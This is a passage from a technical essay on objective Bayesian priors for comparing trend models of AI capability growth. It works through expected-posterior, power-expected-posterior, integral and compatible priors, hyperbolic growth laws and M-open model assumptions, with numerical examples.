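At date t*, the steady-growth term bt* and the accelerating term ct*² both have variance 2. With observation error included, both models predict a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. A single real observation at t* therefore gives a Bayes factor of 1, whatever its value.

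Expected-posterior priors correctly favour neither model after one observation, because both curves can pass through any single point. Flat priors of height one would instead favour steady growth by four to one after an observation at year four, and by 48 to one if time were measured in months.

Statisticians call this property predictive matching. *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues, 2018) reviews the criteria for model-comparison priors that Bayarri and colleagues drew up in 2012, and reports that predictive matching is considered the most crucial. Another criterion is that changing the measurement units should not affect the answer. The priors above meet it because t* has units of its own. If time is in months, t* = 1 year becomes t* = 12 months, and the standard deviation of b changes from 1.41 per year to 0.118 per month, which is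 the same rate.

For a normal prior with mean zero and variance V, the marginal likelihood is

m = (2π)^(−2) · (1 + VS)^(−1/2) · exp( −½ [ Σy² − V(Σxy)²/(1 + VS) ] ),

where x is t or t² and S = Σx², as before. The results depend on the date of the imaginary observation:

| Date t* (years) | Prior standard deviation of b | Prior standard deviation of c | Bayes factor for steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
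| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.088 | 4.1 |

From even prior odds, the posterior probability of steady growth ranges from 62% to 87%, depending on t*. With t* = 1, the two models agree about the first year and then diverge. A value of c one prior standard deviation above zero implies that y reaches 22.6 by year four, which is a time horizon more than six billion times as long as at the start. The accelerating model spreads much of its probability over such outcomes, which lowers its marginal likelihood. With t* = 4, both priors are so narrow that they conflict with the data. The conflict is worse for the accelerating model, because the best-fitting c lies 3.3 prior standard deviations from zero, while the best-fitting slope, 1.03, lies 2.9 away.

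The choice of t* replaces the choice of time unit in the earlier calculation. This is an improvement because forecasters can discuss when steady and accelerating growth should make the same predictions, whereas the choice between months and years has nothing to do with AI progress.

### How large an imaginary sample, and at which dates?

The usual advice is to use a minimal training sample, as for intrinsic Bayes factors, so that the prior contains little information. One observation was enough in the example because each model had one unknown parameter. A straight line with an unknown intercept, slope and error variance needs three observations at two or more dates. A quadratic needs four, at three or more dates.

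Training samples with the same number of observations can differ greatly in how informative they are. In the example, year four alone provides 53% of the information about b in the four real dates, and 72% of the information about c. Berger and Pericchi developed several schemes for choosing or weighting training samples when their information varies this much. They could not define an optimal scheme, and they leave the choice to statistical judgement.

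To avoid singling out a date, we can draw it at random from the real dates before generating the imaginary observation, as Berger and Pericchi do in their formal treatment of regression. In the example, each prior then becomes an equal mixture of the four normal distributions in the table, and the Bayes factor for steady growth is 2.8. The drawback is that the two models no longer make exactly the same predictions at any one date.

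### Where should the imaginary data come from?

Berger lists three sources for m*: the simplest model that all the candidates contain, a distribution elicited from an expert, and the real data.

The simplest shared model is the usual choice for generating the imaginary data. Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper (2014), in *Power-Expected-Posterior Priors for Variable Selection in Gaussian Linear Models*, compare this choice to a sceptical prior, because it centres each larger model's prior on the parameter values that would reduce that model to the simple one. It also makes the method essentially equivalent to the arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor, except that the result comes from an actual prior.

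For AI trends, the no-growth model is a poor source, since nobody expected capabilities to stay constant. In the example, the prior standard deviation of b is √2 times the observation error, divided by t*, so more accurate measurements would concentrate the prior more tightly around zero growth. With an error of 0.3 instead of 1 and t* = 1, the fitted slope of 1.03 would lie 2.4 prior standard deviations from zero.

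A straight line is a much better source of imaginary observations when the question is whether growth has accelerated, because both the quadratic and the piecewise line contain it as a special case. Suppose a line with flat priors on its intercept and slope generates three imaginary observations, at the start, middle and end of a six-year record, and log horizons scatter around the trend with a known standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of about 1.6. The quadratic's curvature c then gets a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.096 per year squared. A curvature of one standard deviation would raise the yearly growth rate of the log horizon by 1.15 over the six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated a long-run rate of about 1.22, so under this prior a doubling of the growth rate is quite possible and a tenfold rise is very unlikely, which many forecasters could accept as a starting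 point.

The hyperbola and the logistic curve contain only flat lines, which brings back the unrealistic no-growth source.

An elicited m* does not require a shared model. People often find it easier to judge observable quantities than the parameters of a hyperbola, and one judgement about the data can be used to set the priors in every model. Suppose that, before the four observations came in, a forecaster expected the horizon to grow about twentyfold by year four, with a two-thirds chance that growth would be between 4.5-fold and 90-fold. This corresponds to y* ~ N(3, 1.5²) at t* = 4. The same two steps as before give b a prior with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.45, and c a prior with mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.11. The Bayes factor for steady growth is 2.6. It is hard to find a forecaster in 2026 whose expectations do not already reflect the data being analysed.

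### Using the real data to build the prior

The third option is to draw the imaginary samples from the real observations. Berger and Pericchi define the empirical version as the average of the posteriors from all L minimal training samples in the data:

πᵢ*(θᵢ) = (1/L) Σₗ πᵢ(θᵢ | y(l)).

Averaging each model's posteriors over the training samples before computing the Bayes factor gives each model one prior. Intrinsic Bayes factors use the same training samples but average the Bayes factors instead.

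In the example, the prior on b is an equal mixture of four normal distributions, centred at 1.10, 0.95, 1.07 and 1.03, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. For c, the centres are 1.10, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.26. The Bayes factor for steady growth is 3.3. The forecaster does not need an imaginary date, a base model or elicited expectations.

The objection is that every observation counts twice, in the prior and in the likelihood. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) argues that using data twice contradicts the interpretation of conditional probability and very often leads to overfitting, but does not rule it out entirely. In a related setting, *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) warns that training an improper prior and then checking the model on the same data can miss clearly inappropriate models.

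Using the data twice can also favour one model. Compared with the no-growth priors at t* = 1, the empirical priors make the four observations 4.0 times as probable under steady growth and 7.9 times as probable under acceleration. Acceleration gains more because its earlier prior was further from the data. Some of that gain is a fair correction of a bad prior, but some comes from setting the prior after seeing the data, and the calculation cannot separate the two. The problem would be minor with hundreds of observations, because the posteriors from small training samples would be vague relative to the whole data set, but it is not minor with four.

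### Weakening the imaginary data

Even a minimal imaginary sample can have too much influence when there are few real observations. Kwa and colleagues' faster trend for 2024 and 2025 was based on seven AI systems, and the minimal imaginary sample for a quadratic with unknown error variance would add four. Fouskakis and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated regression with 15 possible predictors. When they kept only 20 observations, the minimal imaginary sample had 17 and substantially shifted the estimates of several coefficients.

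The power-expected-posterior prior is meant to prevent this. It raises the likelihood of the imaginary data to the power 1/δ, with δ at least one, and rescales the result into a probability density. For normal errors, this multiplies the error variance of the imaginary data by δ. If δ equals the number of imaginary observations, an imaginary sample of any size carries about as much information as a single data point. The forecaster can then place one imaginary observation at each real date instead of choosing a training sample.

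In the example, four imaginary observations at years 1 to 4, generated by no growth with δ = 4, lead to

b ~ N(0, 8/30) and c ~ N(0, 8/354).

The numbers 30 and 354 are the two values of S, so each prior's width is proportional to the uncertainty in estimating its parameter from the four dates. The factor 1 + VS is 9 in both models and cancels. The Bayes factor is then the ratio of the best fits, 2.46, raised to the power 8/9, which is 2.2 in favor of steady growth. Without the weakening (δ = 1), the power would be 2/3 and the Bayes factor 1.8.

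Fouskakis and colleagues also measured how much the Bayes factor depends on the choice of training sample. They compared two regression models on 50 simulated observations, repeating each method with 100 randomly chosen training samples. The table gives the ratio of the largest to the smallest Bayes factor for each method. The power-expected-posterior results are for the version that starts from an improper baseline prior.

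| Method | 6 training observations | 17 training observations | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic Bayes factor | over 2,300 | about 138 | – |
| Expected-posterior prior | about 125 | 7.4 | – |
| Power-expected-posterior prior | 28 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With six training observations, the intrinsic Bayes factor ranged from 0.005 to 11.9, so an analyst who used only one training sample could have reached the opposite conclusion by chance. The only variation left in the last column is simulation error.

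The weaker prior also predicted better on real data. Fouskakis and colleagues fitted a nine-variable model to half of a set of 330 ozone readings from the Los Angeles area and predicted the other half, repeating this 50 times. The average error was 0.60 with the power-expected-posterior prior and 0.75 with the ordinary expected-posterior prior.

Making the imaginary data less informative widens the prior on each extra parameter, which penalizes flexibility more heavily. Fouskakis and colleagues prove that, with an improper baseline prior, their Bayes factors approach those of BIC in large samples. On the ozone data, their method ranked a model with nine variables first, while the average intrinsic Bayes factor ranked one with 14 first. For AI trends, their method would require stronger evidence of a bend or a break before ranking either above a straight line. It also shares BIC's difficulty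 in defining the sample size. Consonni and colleagues caution that the information in "one data point" is clear for independent observations but needs careful thought in other cases.

If the forecaster models successes and failures on individual tasks instead of the estimated time horizons, the errors are not normal and the rescaled likelihood may no longer have a standard form. *Power-Expected-Posterior Priors for Generalized Linear Models* (Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Perrakis, 2015) offers two alternative definitions that cover such data. It also allows a prior on δ, so the forecaster need not fix the strength of the imaginary data in advance.

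### Computing the marginal likelihood

Outside simple cases, no formula exists for the average over imaginary samples, and the forecaster has to simulate it. Substituting the expected-posterior prior into the marginal likelihood and rearranging gives

mᵢ*(y) = mᵢ(y) × E[ m*(y*) / mᵢ(y*) ],

where mᵢ(y) is the marginal likelihood under the baseline prior, and the expectation is over imaginary data that model i predicts after fitting the real data. For model 1 in the example, a program draws b from its posterior and then draws y* = bt* plus a normal error. It computes the ratio in the brackets, repeats this a few thousand times, and multiplies the mean ratio by mᵢ(y). An arbitrary constant in the baseline prior appears in mᵢ(y) and again in the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels here as well.

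Fouskakis and colleagues tested four simulation schemes of this kind on their weakened priors. With 1,000 draws, the two schemes that generate imaginary data from the fitted model estimated the log marginal likelihood with a standard error of about 0.03, which is an error of about 3% in the marginal likelihood. The other two had standard errors 20 and 30 times larger.

Alternatively, Berger treats the imaginary sample as another unknown and samples it together with the parameters using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by a guided random walk. Both approaches require mᵢ(y*) for every imaginary sample. There is a formula for this if the model is a straight line or a quadratic, but a hyperbola or a logistic curve requires another integral, which a computer can still evaluate for three or four parameters, though more slowly.

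### Parameters that no training sample can pin down

The construction assumes that a large enough imaginary sample turns the baseline prior into a proper distribution. *Laplace Power-expected-posterior priors for generalized linear models with applications to logistic regression* (2021) points out that this assumption is implicit. It holds after a few observations for the slope of a line or the curvature of a quadratic, but fails at every sample size for the singularity date of a hyperbola.

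The four observations show why. A hyperbola that starts at zero with slope s and becomes infinite at time T is

y = st / (1 − t/T).

As T grows, the hyperbola approaches the straight line y = st. If the singularity comes one year after the last observation, the data are only 0.12 times as probable under the best-fitting hyperbola as under the best-fitting straight line. The ratio rises to 0.83 if the singularity comes six years after, 0.97 at 16 years, and almost exactly 1 at 96 years. The range of slopes that fit well also settles at a constant width, so the likelihood averaged over the slope levels off and then stays level however far T increases.

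Under a flat prior on T, this constant height extends over an infinite range, so the total is infinite. More observations, real or imaginary, would change the height, but with normal errors they could never reduce it to zero. Weakening the imaginary data does not help either, because a positive constant raised to the power 1/δ is still positive. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of T also gives an infinite total, though the total grows more slowly as the range of T is extended.

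The likelihood levels off in the same way once the logistic curve's ceiling is far above the observed capabilities, so a flat prior on the ceiling also gives an improper posterior.

A break date near either end of the imaginary sample causes a problem. The closer the break is to the last imaginary date, the less information the sample contains about the slope after it, and with a flat prior on the change of slope the total again becomes infinite. The forecaster can solve this by starting the imaginary dates well before the earliest possible break and extending them beyond the latest one. This is an advantage over training on real data, whose dates are fixed.

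Cutting off the flat prior on T at some distant year makes it proper, but the result then depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10,000 years away, about 99% of the prior probability is on singularities more than a century away, where the hyperbola is indistinguishable from a line over the observed period. As the cut-off moves further away, the two models' predictions converge and the Bayes factor between them tends to one. This differs from the earlier examples, where widening the prior penalised the more flexible model without limit.

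The forecaster therefore needs a proper prior on T that represents a real opinion. Expected-posterior priors can still handle the slope. For each value of T, the forecaster builds the prior on s from the imaginary data, then averages over the chosen prior on T. Suppose the singularity lies between 1 and 100 years after the last observation. With four no-growth imaginary observations and δ = 4, the Bayes factor for the hyperbola against the straight line is 0.97 if the prior is flat in the number of years, about 0.8 if it is flat in the logarithm, and about 0.5 if it is flat in the reciprocal. The reciprocal prior gives the lowest value because it puts more weight on early singularities, and data this straight are evidence against those.

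None of the three results is decisive, because four noisy points provide little evidence about a singularity decades away. With a longer or more curved record, the results under the same three priors could differ much more. A forecaster who compares hyperbolic with exponential growth in AI capabilities has to justify the choice of prior on grounds other than the trend data, such as how strongly better AI systems speed up AI research.

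## What links the priors when the candidates share no simple baseline?

Expected-posterior priors work best when a simple model inside all the candidates can generate the imaginary data, but the hyperbola and the logistic curve share no realistic model of this kind. Statisticians can instead use integral priors, where each candidate generates the imaginary data for its rivals, or compatible priors, where the forecaster puts one prior on a larger model that contains all the candidates and derives each candidate's prior from it. Compatible priors suit AI trends better because the forecaster can state an opinion about growth once and apply it to every curve, though the result depends on how the forecaster derives each curve's prior.

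### Priors built from the rival's predictions

Cano, Salmerón and Robert introduced integral priors in 2008 for comparing two models, nested or not. Salmerón and colleagues define them by a pair of equations:

π₁*(θ₁) = ∫ π₁(θ₁ | y*) m₂*(y*) dy*,

π₂*(θ₂) = ∫ π₂(θ₂ | y*) m₁*(y*) dy*.

As before, πᵢ(θᵢ | y*) is the posterior that model i's baseline prior gives after an imaginary sample y*. The new term, mᵢ*(y*), is the distribution of data that model i predicts under its integral prior. Each equation has the form of an expected-posterior prior, except that the rival model's predictive distribution replaces the common one. Salmerón, Cano and Robert (2013) justify this in *Objective Bayesian hypothesis testing in binomial regression models with integral prior distributions* by treating the two models as equally valid before the data arrive.

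Each unknown prior appears in the other's equation, and a solution by hand is rarely possible. A computer can instead repeat four steps:

1. Draw an imaginary sample from model 1 with its current parameters θ₁.
2. Draw θ₂ from model 2's posterior given that sample.
3. Draw a new imaginary sample from model 2 with parameters θ₂.
4. Draw a new θ₁ from model 1's posterior given the new sample.

The result is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each value depends only on the one before it. If the chain converges, the values of θ₁ follow π₁* in the long run and those of θ₂ follow π₂*. The Bayes factor is then the average likelihood of the real data over one set of values, divided by the average over the other.

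The four-point example, which compares steady growth y = bt with accelerating growth y = ct², shows what can go wrong. Suppose each imaginary sample is one observation at date t*. The models predict heights of bt* and ct*², and each of the four steps adds an independent error with variance 1 to the height. The height therefore follows a random walk that never settles into a stable distribution, and both integral priors are flat.

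They are still better than two separate flat priors, because the equations fix the ratio of the arbitrary constants. Both priors have the same density per unit of predicted height at t*, so the Bayes factor for steady growth is 8.4/t* whatever the unit of time. An intrinsic Bayes factor trained on one observation at t* has the same value.

### Three models and the order of simulation

With three models, the order in which the chain visits them changes the priors. Suppose the third candidate is no growth and t* = 1. If the chain always goes from no growth to steady growth to acceleration, b gets a prior variance of 2 and c gets 4, because each step away from the fixed no-growth model adds 2. The Bayes factor for steady growth over acceleration is then 9.2. If the chain always goes from no growth to acceleration to steady growth, the variances swap and the Bayes factor is 5.3.

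Salmerón and colleagues therefore pick the order at random in every round, except that a round cannot begin with the model that ended the previous one. In this example, the random order gives each parameter a mixture of normal priors with variances 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the Bayes factor is 7.0.

### Compact copies

To keep the chain from drifting away, Salmerón and colleagues add an artificial copy of each model, with parameters restricted to a compact region. The baseline prior has a finite integral over that region, so it is proper there and the copy needs no imaginary data. Every round of the chain passes through a copy, and each time the chain reaches one, it draws that copy's parameters afresh, regardless of their earlier values. Salmerón and colleagues prove that the integral priors then exist, are unique and are proper. The copies get a prior probability of zero in the final comparison.

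The forecaster still has to choose the regions. For each parameter, Salmerón and colleagues use an interval that contains all but α of the posterior probability given the real data, where α is typically 5% or less. In the four-point example, 95% intervals restrict the copy of b to 0.67–1.39 and the copy of c to 0.19–0.40. The Bayes factor for steady growth is then 8.4 with t* = 1 and 2.2 with t* = 4. The copies make the priors proper but hardly change the comparison, which still depends on the imaginary date.

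Salmerón and colleagues applied the method to Berger and Mortera's problem of whether the mean of a normal distribution is negative, zero or positive. They simulated 15 observations with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, and gave the three hypotheses equal prior probabilities.

| Method | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral priors (α = 0.005) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Fractional Bayes factor | 41% | 53% | 6% |
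| Median intrinsic Bayes factor | 28% | 63% | 9% |

Only the integral priors ranked the true hypothesis first. But this was a single data set, and Salmerón and colleagues consider the evidence between the negative and zero hypotheses negligible under all three methods. Raising α to 0.05 changed the probabilities by at most two percentage points. In another of their examples, about the mean of an exponential distribution, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.001 moved the Bayes factor from 8.98 to 9.16. The simulation error was 0.02, so the choice of region had a real but small effect.

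A more serious concern is that the regions come from the real data, so the data are used twice. Salmerón and colleagues mention that researchers could instead use a range of values they consider possible, though this might change the integral priors.

Some analyses of pass-or-fail results on individual tasks don't need copies. For regressions with yes-or-no outcomes, Salmerón and colleagues showed in the 2013 paper that only finitely many imaginary samples are possible, so the chain always settles. At each step, they also redraw the conditions of the imaginary observations from those in the real data, so the next step compensates for an unusually informative sample.

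Like expected-posterior priors, integral priors cannot supply a prior for the hyperbola's singularity date. The forecaster could give the hyperbola a proper prior, which the method would leave unchanged. But in a comparison with the straight line, the line's prior would then come from data that the hyperbola predicts, and someone sceptical of hyperbolic growth might not accept a prior obtained that way.

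### One growth law for several candidates

A larger model avoids having to choose which rival generates the data. One growth law for the time horizon H is

dH/dt = aHᵏ,

where a and k are constants. Dividing by H shows that the logarithm of the horizon grows at the rate aHᵏ⁻¹. If k = 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the solution is

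H(t) = H₀ (1 − t/tₛ)^(−1/(k−1)), with tₛ = 1/((k − 1)g₀).

Here H₀ is the horizon today, g₀ is today's growth rate, and tₛ is the time until the horizon becomes infinite. Growth is exactly hyperbolic at k = 2 and has the same kind of singularity for every k above 1. With a doubling time of six months today, small differences in k have large consequences:

| k | Increase in growth rate per doubling | Time until the singularity |
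|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.7% | 72 years |
| 1.05 | 3.5% | 14 years |
| 1.1 | 7.2% | 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | 41% | 1.4 years |

The hyperbola in the first section's table has its singularity in the log horizon, not in the horizon itself. Replacing H in the same law with the log horizon minus the curve's lower limit gives the straight line when k = 0 and the hyperbola when k = 2.

Multiplying by one more factor adds a ceiling U:

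dH/dt = aHᵏ(1 − H/U).

With k = 1, growth is exponential at first and levels off as the horizon approaches U. With k above 1, the growth rate rises and then falls, without a singularity. The rate peaks when H reaches (k − 1)/k of the ceiling, which is only 9% for k = 1.1. Writing the ceiling as w = 1/U lets the finite value w = 0 represent "no ceiling".

Exponential growth (k = 1, w = 0) is now a special case of both accelerating growth and growth with a ceiling, so the candidates share a realistic baseline. *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Constrained Analysis of Variance Models* (Consonni and Paroli, 2014) describes how to use one. The analyst compares each of two non-nested models with the smaller model that both contain, then divides one Bayes factor by the other. The result is consistent as long as the smaller model has the same prior in both comparisons.

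The law also makes the prior on the singularity date easier to discuss. For a given g₀, a flat prior on k is a flat prior on the reciprocal of the time until the singularity, which favours early dates. A forecaster who finds this too aggressive can put more probability near k = 1.

The prior should be on g₀ and k rather than on a and k, because the unit of a depends on k. Measuring the horizon in hours instead of minutes multiplies a by 1.5 if k = 1.1 but leaves it unchanged if k = 1. Priors on a and k that are independent when the horizon is in minutes are therefore not independent when it is in hours.

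### Deriving the straight line's prior from the quadratic's

Once the larger model has a prior, the forecaster must derive one for each smaller model. In 2001, Philip Dawid and Steffen Lauritzen set out several ways to do this. Consonni and Veronese reviewed these methods and tested them for linear regression in *Compatibility of Prior Specifications Across Linear Models* (2008).

A quadratic illustrates the differences with simple arithmetic. Let the log horizon be a + bt + ct² over a record of T = 6 years, with independent priors b ~ N(2, 0.5²) and c ~ N(0.15, 0.1²). The problem is to choose a prior for the slope of the straight line.

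Marginalisation keeps the prior on b and ignores c, so the line's slope has a prior of 2 ± 0.5 (mean and standard deviation). But b is the quadratic's growth rate only at the start of the record, and that rate rises to 3.8 on average by year six. Over those six years, the log horizon rises by an average of 17.4 under the quadratic and 12 under the line, so the quadratic's typical horizon ends up about 220 times the line's.

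Conditioning uses the distribution of b given c = 0. The two parameters are independent here, so the slope is again 2 ± 0.5. Unlike marginalisation, conditioning takes the restriction c = 0 into account. But the event c = 0 has probability zero, and the answer depends on how the forecaster describes it. The condition c/b = 0 defines the same straight lines, yet it gives a slope of 2.1 ± 0.48. Consonni and Veronese identify this as an instance of the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. Dawid and Lauritzen proposed a correction, Jeffreys conditioning, that removes the dependence on the description. In this example, with a known error variance, it gives 2 ± 0.5 under either description. In other problems it can turn a proper prior into an improper one.

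Kullback-Leibler projection replaces each quadratic with the straight line closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With normal errors, this line is the least-squares fit to the quadratic. If the observations are spread evenly over the record, the line's slope is b + cT, which has mean 2 + 6 × 0.15 = 2.9 and standard deviation √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78.

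Moving the time origin to the middle of the record leaves the quadratic unchanged, except that b becomes the growth rate in year three.

| Derivation | Slope, time counted from the start | Slope, time counted from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 2.0 ± 0.50 | 2.9 ± 0.78 |
| Conditioning on c = 0 | 2.0 ± 0.50 | 2.0 ± 0.50 |
| Projection | 2.9 ± 0.78 | 2.9 ± 0.78 |

The difference between the two priors affects the comparison. Suppose the record is straight and the data determine its slope precisely. If the slope is 2.9, the data are about 3.2 times as probable under the straight-line model with the projected prior as with the marginal one. If the slope is 2, they are about a third as probable with the projected prior.

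Projection can also adjust the scatter. A line cannot follow the quadratic's bend, so Consonni and Veronese's formula adds the average squared gap between the two curves to the error variance. In the example, the average squared gap is 7.2c². With a scatter of 0.5 around the quadratic and c = 0.15, the scatter around the line becomes 0.64.

### Which derivation works best?

Consonni and Veronese relate the choice among conditioning, marginalisation and projection to the meaning of the smaller model. Conditioning and marginalisation suit a hypothesis that the curvature is zero while everything else stays the same. Projection suits a simpler competing model whose parameters have their own meaning. This is usually the case for trend models, because the slope of a straight line is an average over the record, unlike the quadratic's b.

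Consonni and Veronese left marginalisation out of their simulations, partly because it depends on the parametrisation. They tested the other methods on 50 simulated data sets of 30 observations, with five possible predictors. The table shows how often the true model had the highest Bayes factor, for one setting of the prior on the error variance. In each cell, the first figure is for a prior centred on zero and the second for one centred on the least-squares estimates.

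| True model | Projection | Conditioning | Same default prior in every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 26% / 24% | 6% / 86% | 50% / 48% |
| Three predictors | 68% / 68% | 64% / 18% | 58% / 62% |
| Four predictors | 54% / 50% | 64% / 4% | 40% / 56% |

One theoretical advantage of conditioning is that it gives the same prior whether the analyst goes from the largest model to the smallest directly or through one in between. In the simulations, however, the models selected under conditioning swung between very simple and very complex as the prior settings changed. Projection was more stable, but it often led to too many predictors when none mattered. Consonni and Veronese conclude that projection performs at least as well as the default approach when the prior is centred on the least-squares estimates, unless the truth is close to the model with no predictors. Applied to AI trends,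 projection would tend to find a bend in a straight record because it favours complex models.

The sensitivity of conditioning has a simple explanation. When the smaller model's prior comes from conditioning on c = 0, its Bayes factor against the larger model is

(posterior density of c at zero) / (prior density of c at zero).

The data largely determine the numerator, but the denominator depends only on the prior. If the posterior for c in the example is 0.06 ± 0.03, the ratio is 1.8/1.3, or 1.4 in favour of the straight line. With a prior standard deviation for c of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same data would have favoured the line by a factor of 4.3.

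A related formula applies when the smaller model restricts a parameter to a range. Consonni and Paroli describe truncating the larger model's prior to that range, after which the Bayes factor is the range's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. The prior above gives acceleration (c > 0) a probability of 93%. If the data raise this to 99%, the Bayes factor for acceleration over deceleration is 7.1, and most of the confidence in acceleration comes from the prior.

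### Carrying over predictions instead of parameters

Consonni and Veronese describe a 2001 proposal by Radford Neal to carefully work out a prior for a simple "donor" model and transfer it to a complex "recipient" model. His method resembles expected-posterior priors but is more general.

Suppose the donor is a straight line with a slope of 2 ± 0.5, and the recipient is a quadratic with flat baseline priors. The forecaster draws lines from the donor's prior and uses them to generate the three imaginary observations from the previous section's quadratic example. The curvature gets the same prior as in that example. The quadratic's mean growth rate over the record gets a prior of 2 ± 0.53, which is almost the same as the prior on the donor's slope. The forecaster never has to think about curvature directly.

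An even simpler link is to choose a quantity that every model predicts, such as the growth of the log horizon over the next year, and give it the same prior in each model. The quadratic from the worked example grows by b + c in the first year, so the straight line's slope would get the prior for that sum, 2.15 ± 0.51. Matching the growth over all six years instead gives the slope a prior of 2.9 ± 0.78, the same as projection does. The choice of period matters for the same reason that the choice of the imaginary date t* did earlier.

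For the growth law, matching the curves on total growth over the next year can prevent absurd predictions. If the forecaster instead gives every curve a current growth rate of 2 per year, the curve with k = 1.5 reaches its singularity after exactly one year. To grow by 2 in natural log over the year, that curve has to start at a rate of 1.26, and a curve with k = 1.1 has to start at 1.81. The matched curves diverge after that year. Matching this one quantity doesn't determine how probable each value of k is, so k still needs its own prior.

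### Priors that make selection less necessary

Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, apply a similar idea to increasingly complex models. They call priors predictively consistent if the variance of the predicted signal, excluding observation error, stays bounded and approaches a limit as the analyst adds components.

Independent normal priors usually fail this test, because every new component adds variance. For example, suppose a polynomial in time has a standard normal prior on every coefficient, with time scaled to run from −3 to 3. At the end of the record, the curve has a prior standard deviation of 9.5 if it is quadratic and 258 if it has degree five. If the curve models log horizons, even 9.5 corresponds to a factor of more than 10,000 in the horizon.

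Riha and colleagues use two kinds of prior that avoid this. One is a prior on R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, and it divides that share among the predictors. The other is a Gaussian process, a prior on the whole curve that directly controls its overall variance and smoothness.

One of their experiments closely resembles trend fitting. They simulated 50 observations of a nonlinear pattern with a single predictor, fitted curves with up to 19 polynomial terms or other building blocks, and repeated this 500 times. They scored each model by its expected log predictive density (ELPD), which measures how much probability the model gives to new data. Ordinary polynomials predicted worse as their degree rose, and a rescaled version designed to be more stable eventually did too. Gaussian processes and penalised splines (smooth curves with a penalty on bending) stayed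 accurate at every level of complexity.

They found the same pattern in regressions with many predictors. In one experiment, the analyst added 50 predictors one at a time, but only 15 of them affected the outcome. With independent normal priors, adding more predictors sometimes made predictions worse, so it helped to stop early. With the prior on R², the analyst could include all 50 without losing accuracy.

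Riha and colleagues conclude that choosing a simpler model is often unnecessary when the larger one has a predictively consistent prior. If selection does help, they suggest that the larger model's prior may have put too much weight on nonsensical outcomes. But with 100 observations and a very weak true effect, leaving the effect out gave slightly better predictions than estimating it. They also acknowledge that limited resources can justify a smaller model.

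A model can predict well and still estimate a particular parameter badly. In a simulated trial with 100 background variables, Riha and colleagues put the treatment effect under the same R² prior as everything else. When the signal was weak and the treatment accounted for a fifth of it, the 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time. A separate prior on the treatment effect raised this to 90%. A forecaster who wants to know whether growth is accelerating should likewise avoid a prior that shrinks the curvature along with many minor terms.

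Applied to the growth law, the argument would favor fitting the larger model and reporting the posterior for k over choosing between exponential and hyperbolic growth. This is attractive, but the experiments only partly support it. They cover additive models, which are sums of separate components, and the growth law is not additive. If the prior gives any positive probability to a singularity before a given date, the predicted horizon at that date is also infinite, so the variance cannot stay bounded. The test data also came from the same process as the training data, whereas a forecast of AI capabilities extends a curve well beyond the observed data.

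### Should rival theories share a prior?

One objection to all these methods is that people's priors need not agree, because different theories can justify different expectations. Someone who thinks AI systems will speed up AI research has reason to expect faster growth next year than someone who thinks computing power will run short.

According to Consonni and Veronese, Dawid and Lauritzen largely accept this point. They see no compelling conceptual reason to link the priors, because each prior represents an opinion that assumes a different model. They argue for linking on practical grounds, because it saves the work of setting every prior separately and makes the Bayes factor less sensitive to details of the priors.

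Linking the priors can remove real evidence, though. Suppose one theory predicts growth of 3 ± 0.5 in the log horizon over the next year and another predicts 1.5 ± 0.5. If growth turns out to be 3, the Bayes factor is 90 in favour of the first theory. If the forecaster had given both theories the same prior for next year's growth, the Bayes factor would have been 1. But if the gap between 3 and 1.5 came from default settings and not from the theories, the factor of 90 would be meaningless.

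The sensible compromise is to link the priors where the theories make no prediction and let them differ where the theories disagree. Supporters of each theory should state those disagreements before seeing the data, because it is easy to find a theoretical reason for fast growth after it has happened.

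## What do these methods assume about the truth of the models?

A posterior probability of 80% for steady growth depends on which trend models are listed, and it is calculated on the assumption that one of them produced the data. The priors in the last two sections remove arbitrary units and widths from the comparison, but they don't help if the right curve is missing or the assumption about scatter is wrong. When every candidate is wrong, the Bayes factor can overwhelmingly favor one of them by chance. Scoring the curves on held-out data avoids some of this overconfidence, but the scores are unstable with as few observations as AI trends provide.

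### Is the true trend on the list?

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory* classifies comparisons by how the truth relates to the list of candidates, M. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use these definitions:

- **M-closed:** one of the candidates generated the data, though nobody knows which.
- **M-complete:** the true model is not on the list. The analyst has a fuller model that represents their actual beliefs, but uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.
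- **M-open:** the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down.

Comparisons of AI trends are M-open. The record reflects budgets, chip supplies, new training methods and when companies choose to release their systems, and nobody thinks a three-parameter curve generated it. A forecaster with a detailed simulation of AI research could treat the problem as M-complete and ask which simple curve comes closest to the simulation, but only if they believed the simulation.

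In the M-open setting, a posterior probability of 80% is a curve's weight relative to the other candidates, not the probability that the curve is true. This weight can change when someone adds a curve to the list. Yao and colleagues point out that adding an exact copy of a candidate doubles that candidate's total weight relative to the others. Near-copies have a similar effect. At least four of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted bend continuously upward, so equal prior probabilities for the curves would give such growth a prior probability of at least 50%. Forecasters can avoid this by first dividing the prior probability among broad kinds of growth, then among the curves within each kind.

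### Which wrong model wins?

As data accumulate, the posterior probability usually concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution of the data and f is a candidate, the divergence is

D = ∫ g(y) ln[ g(y) / f(y | θ*) ] dy,

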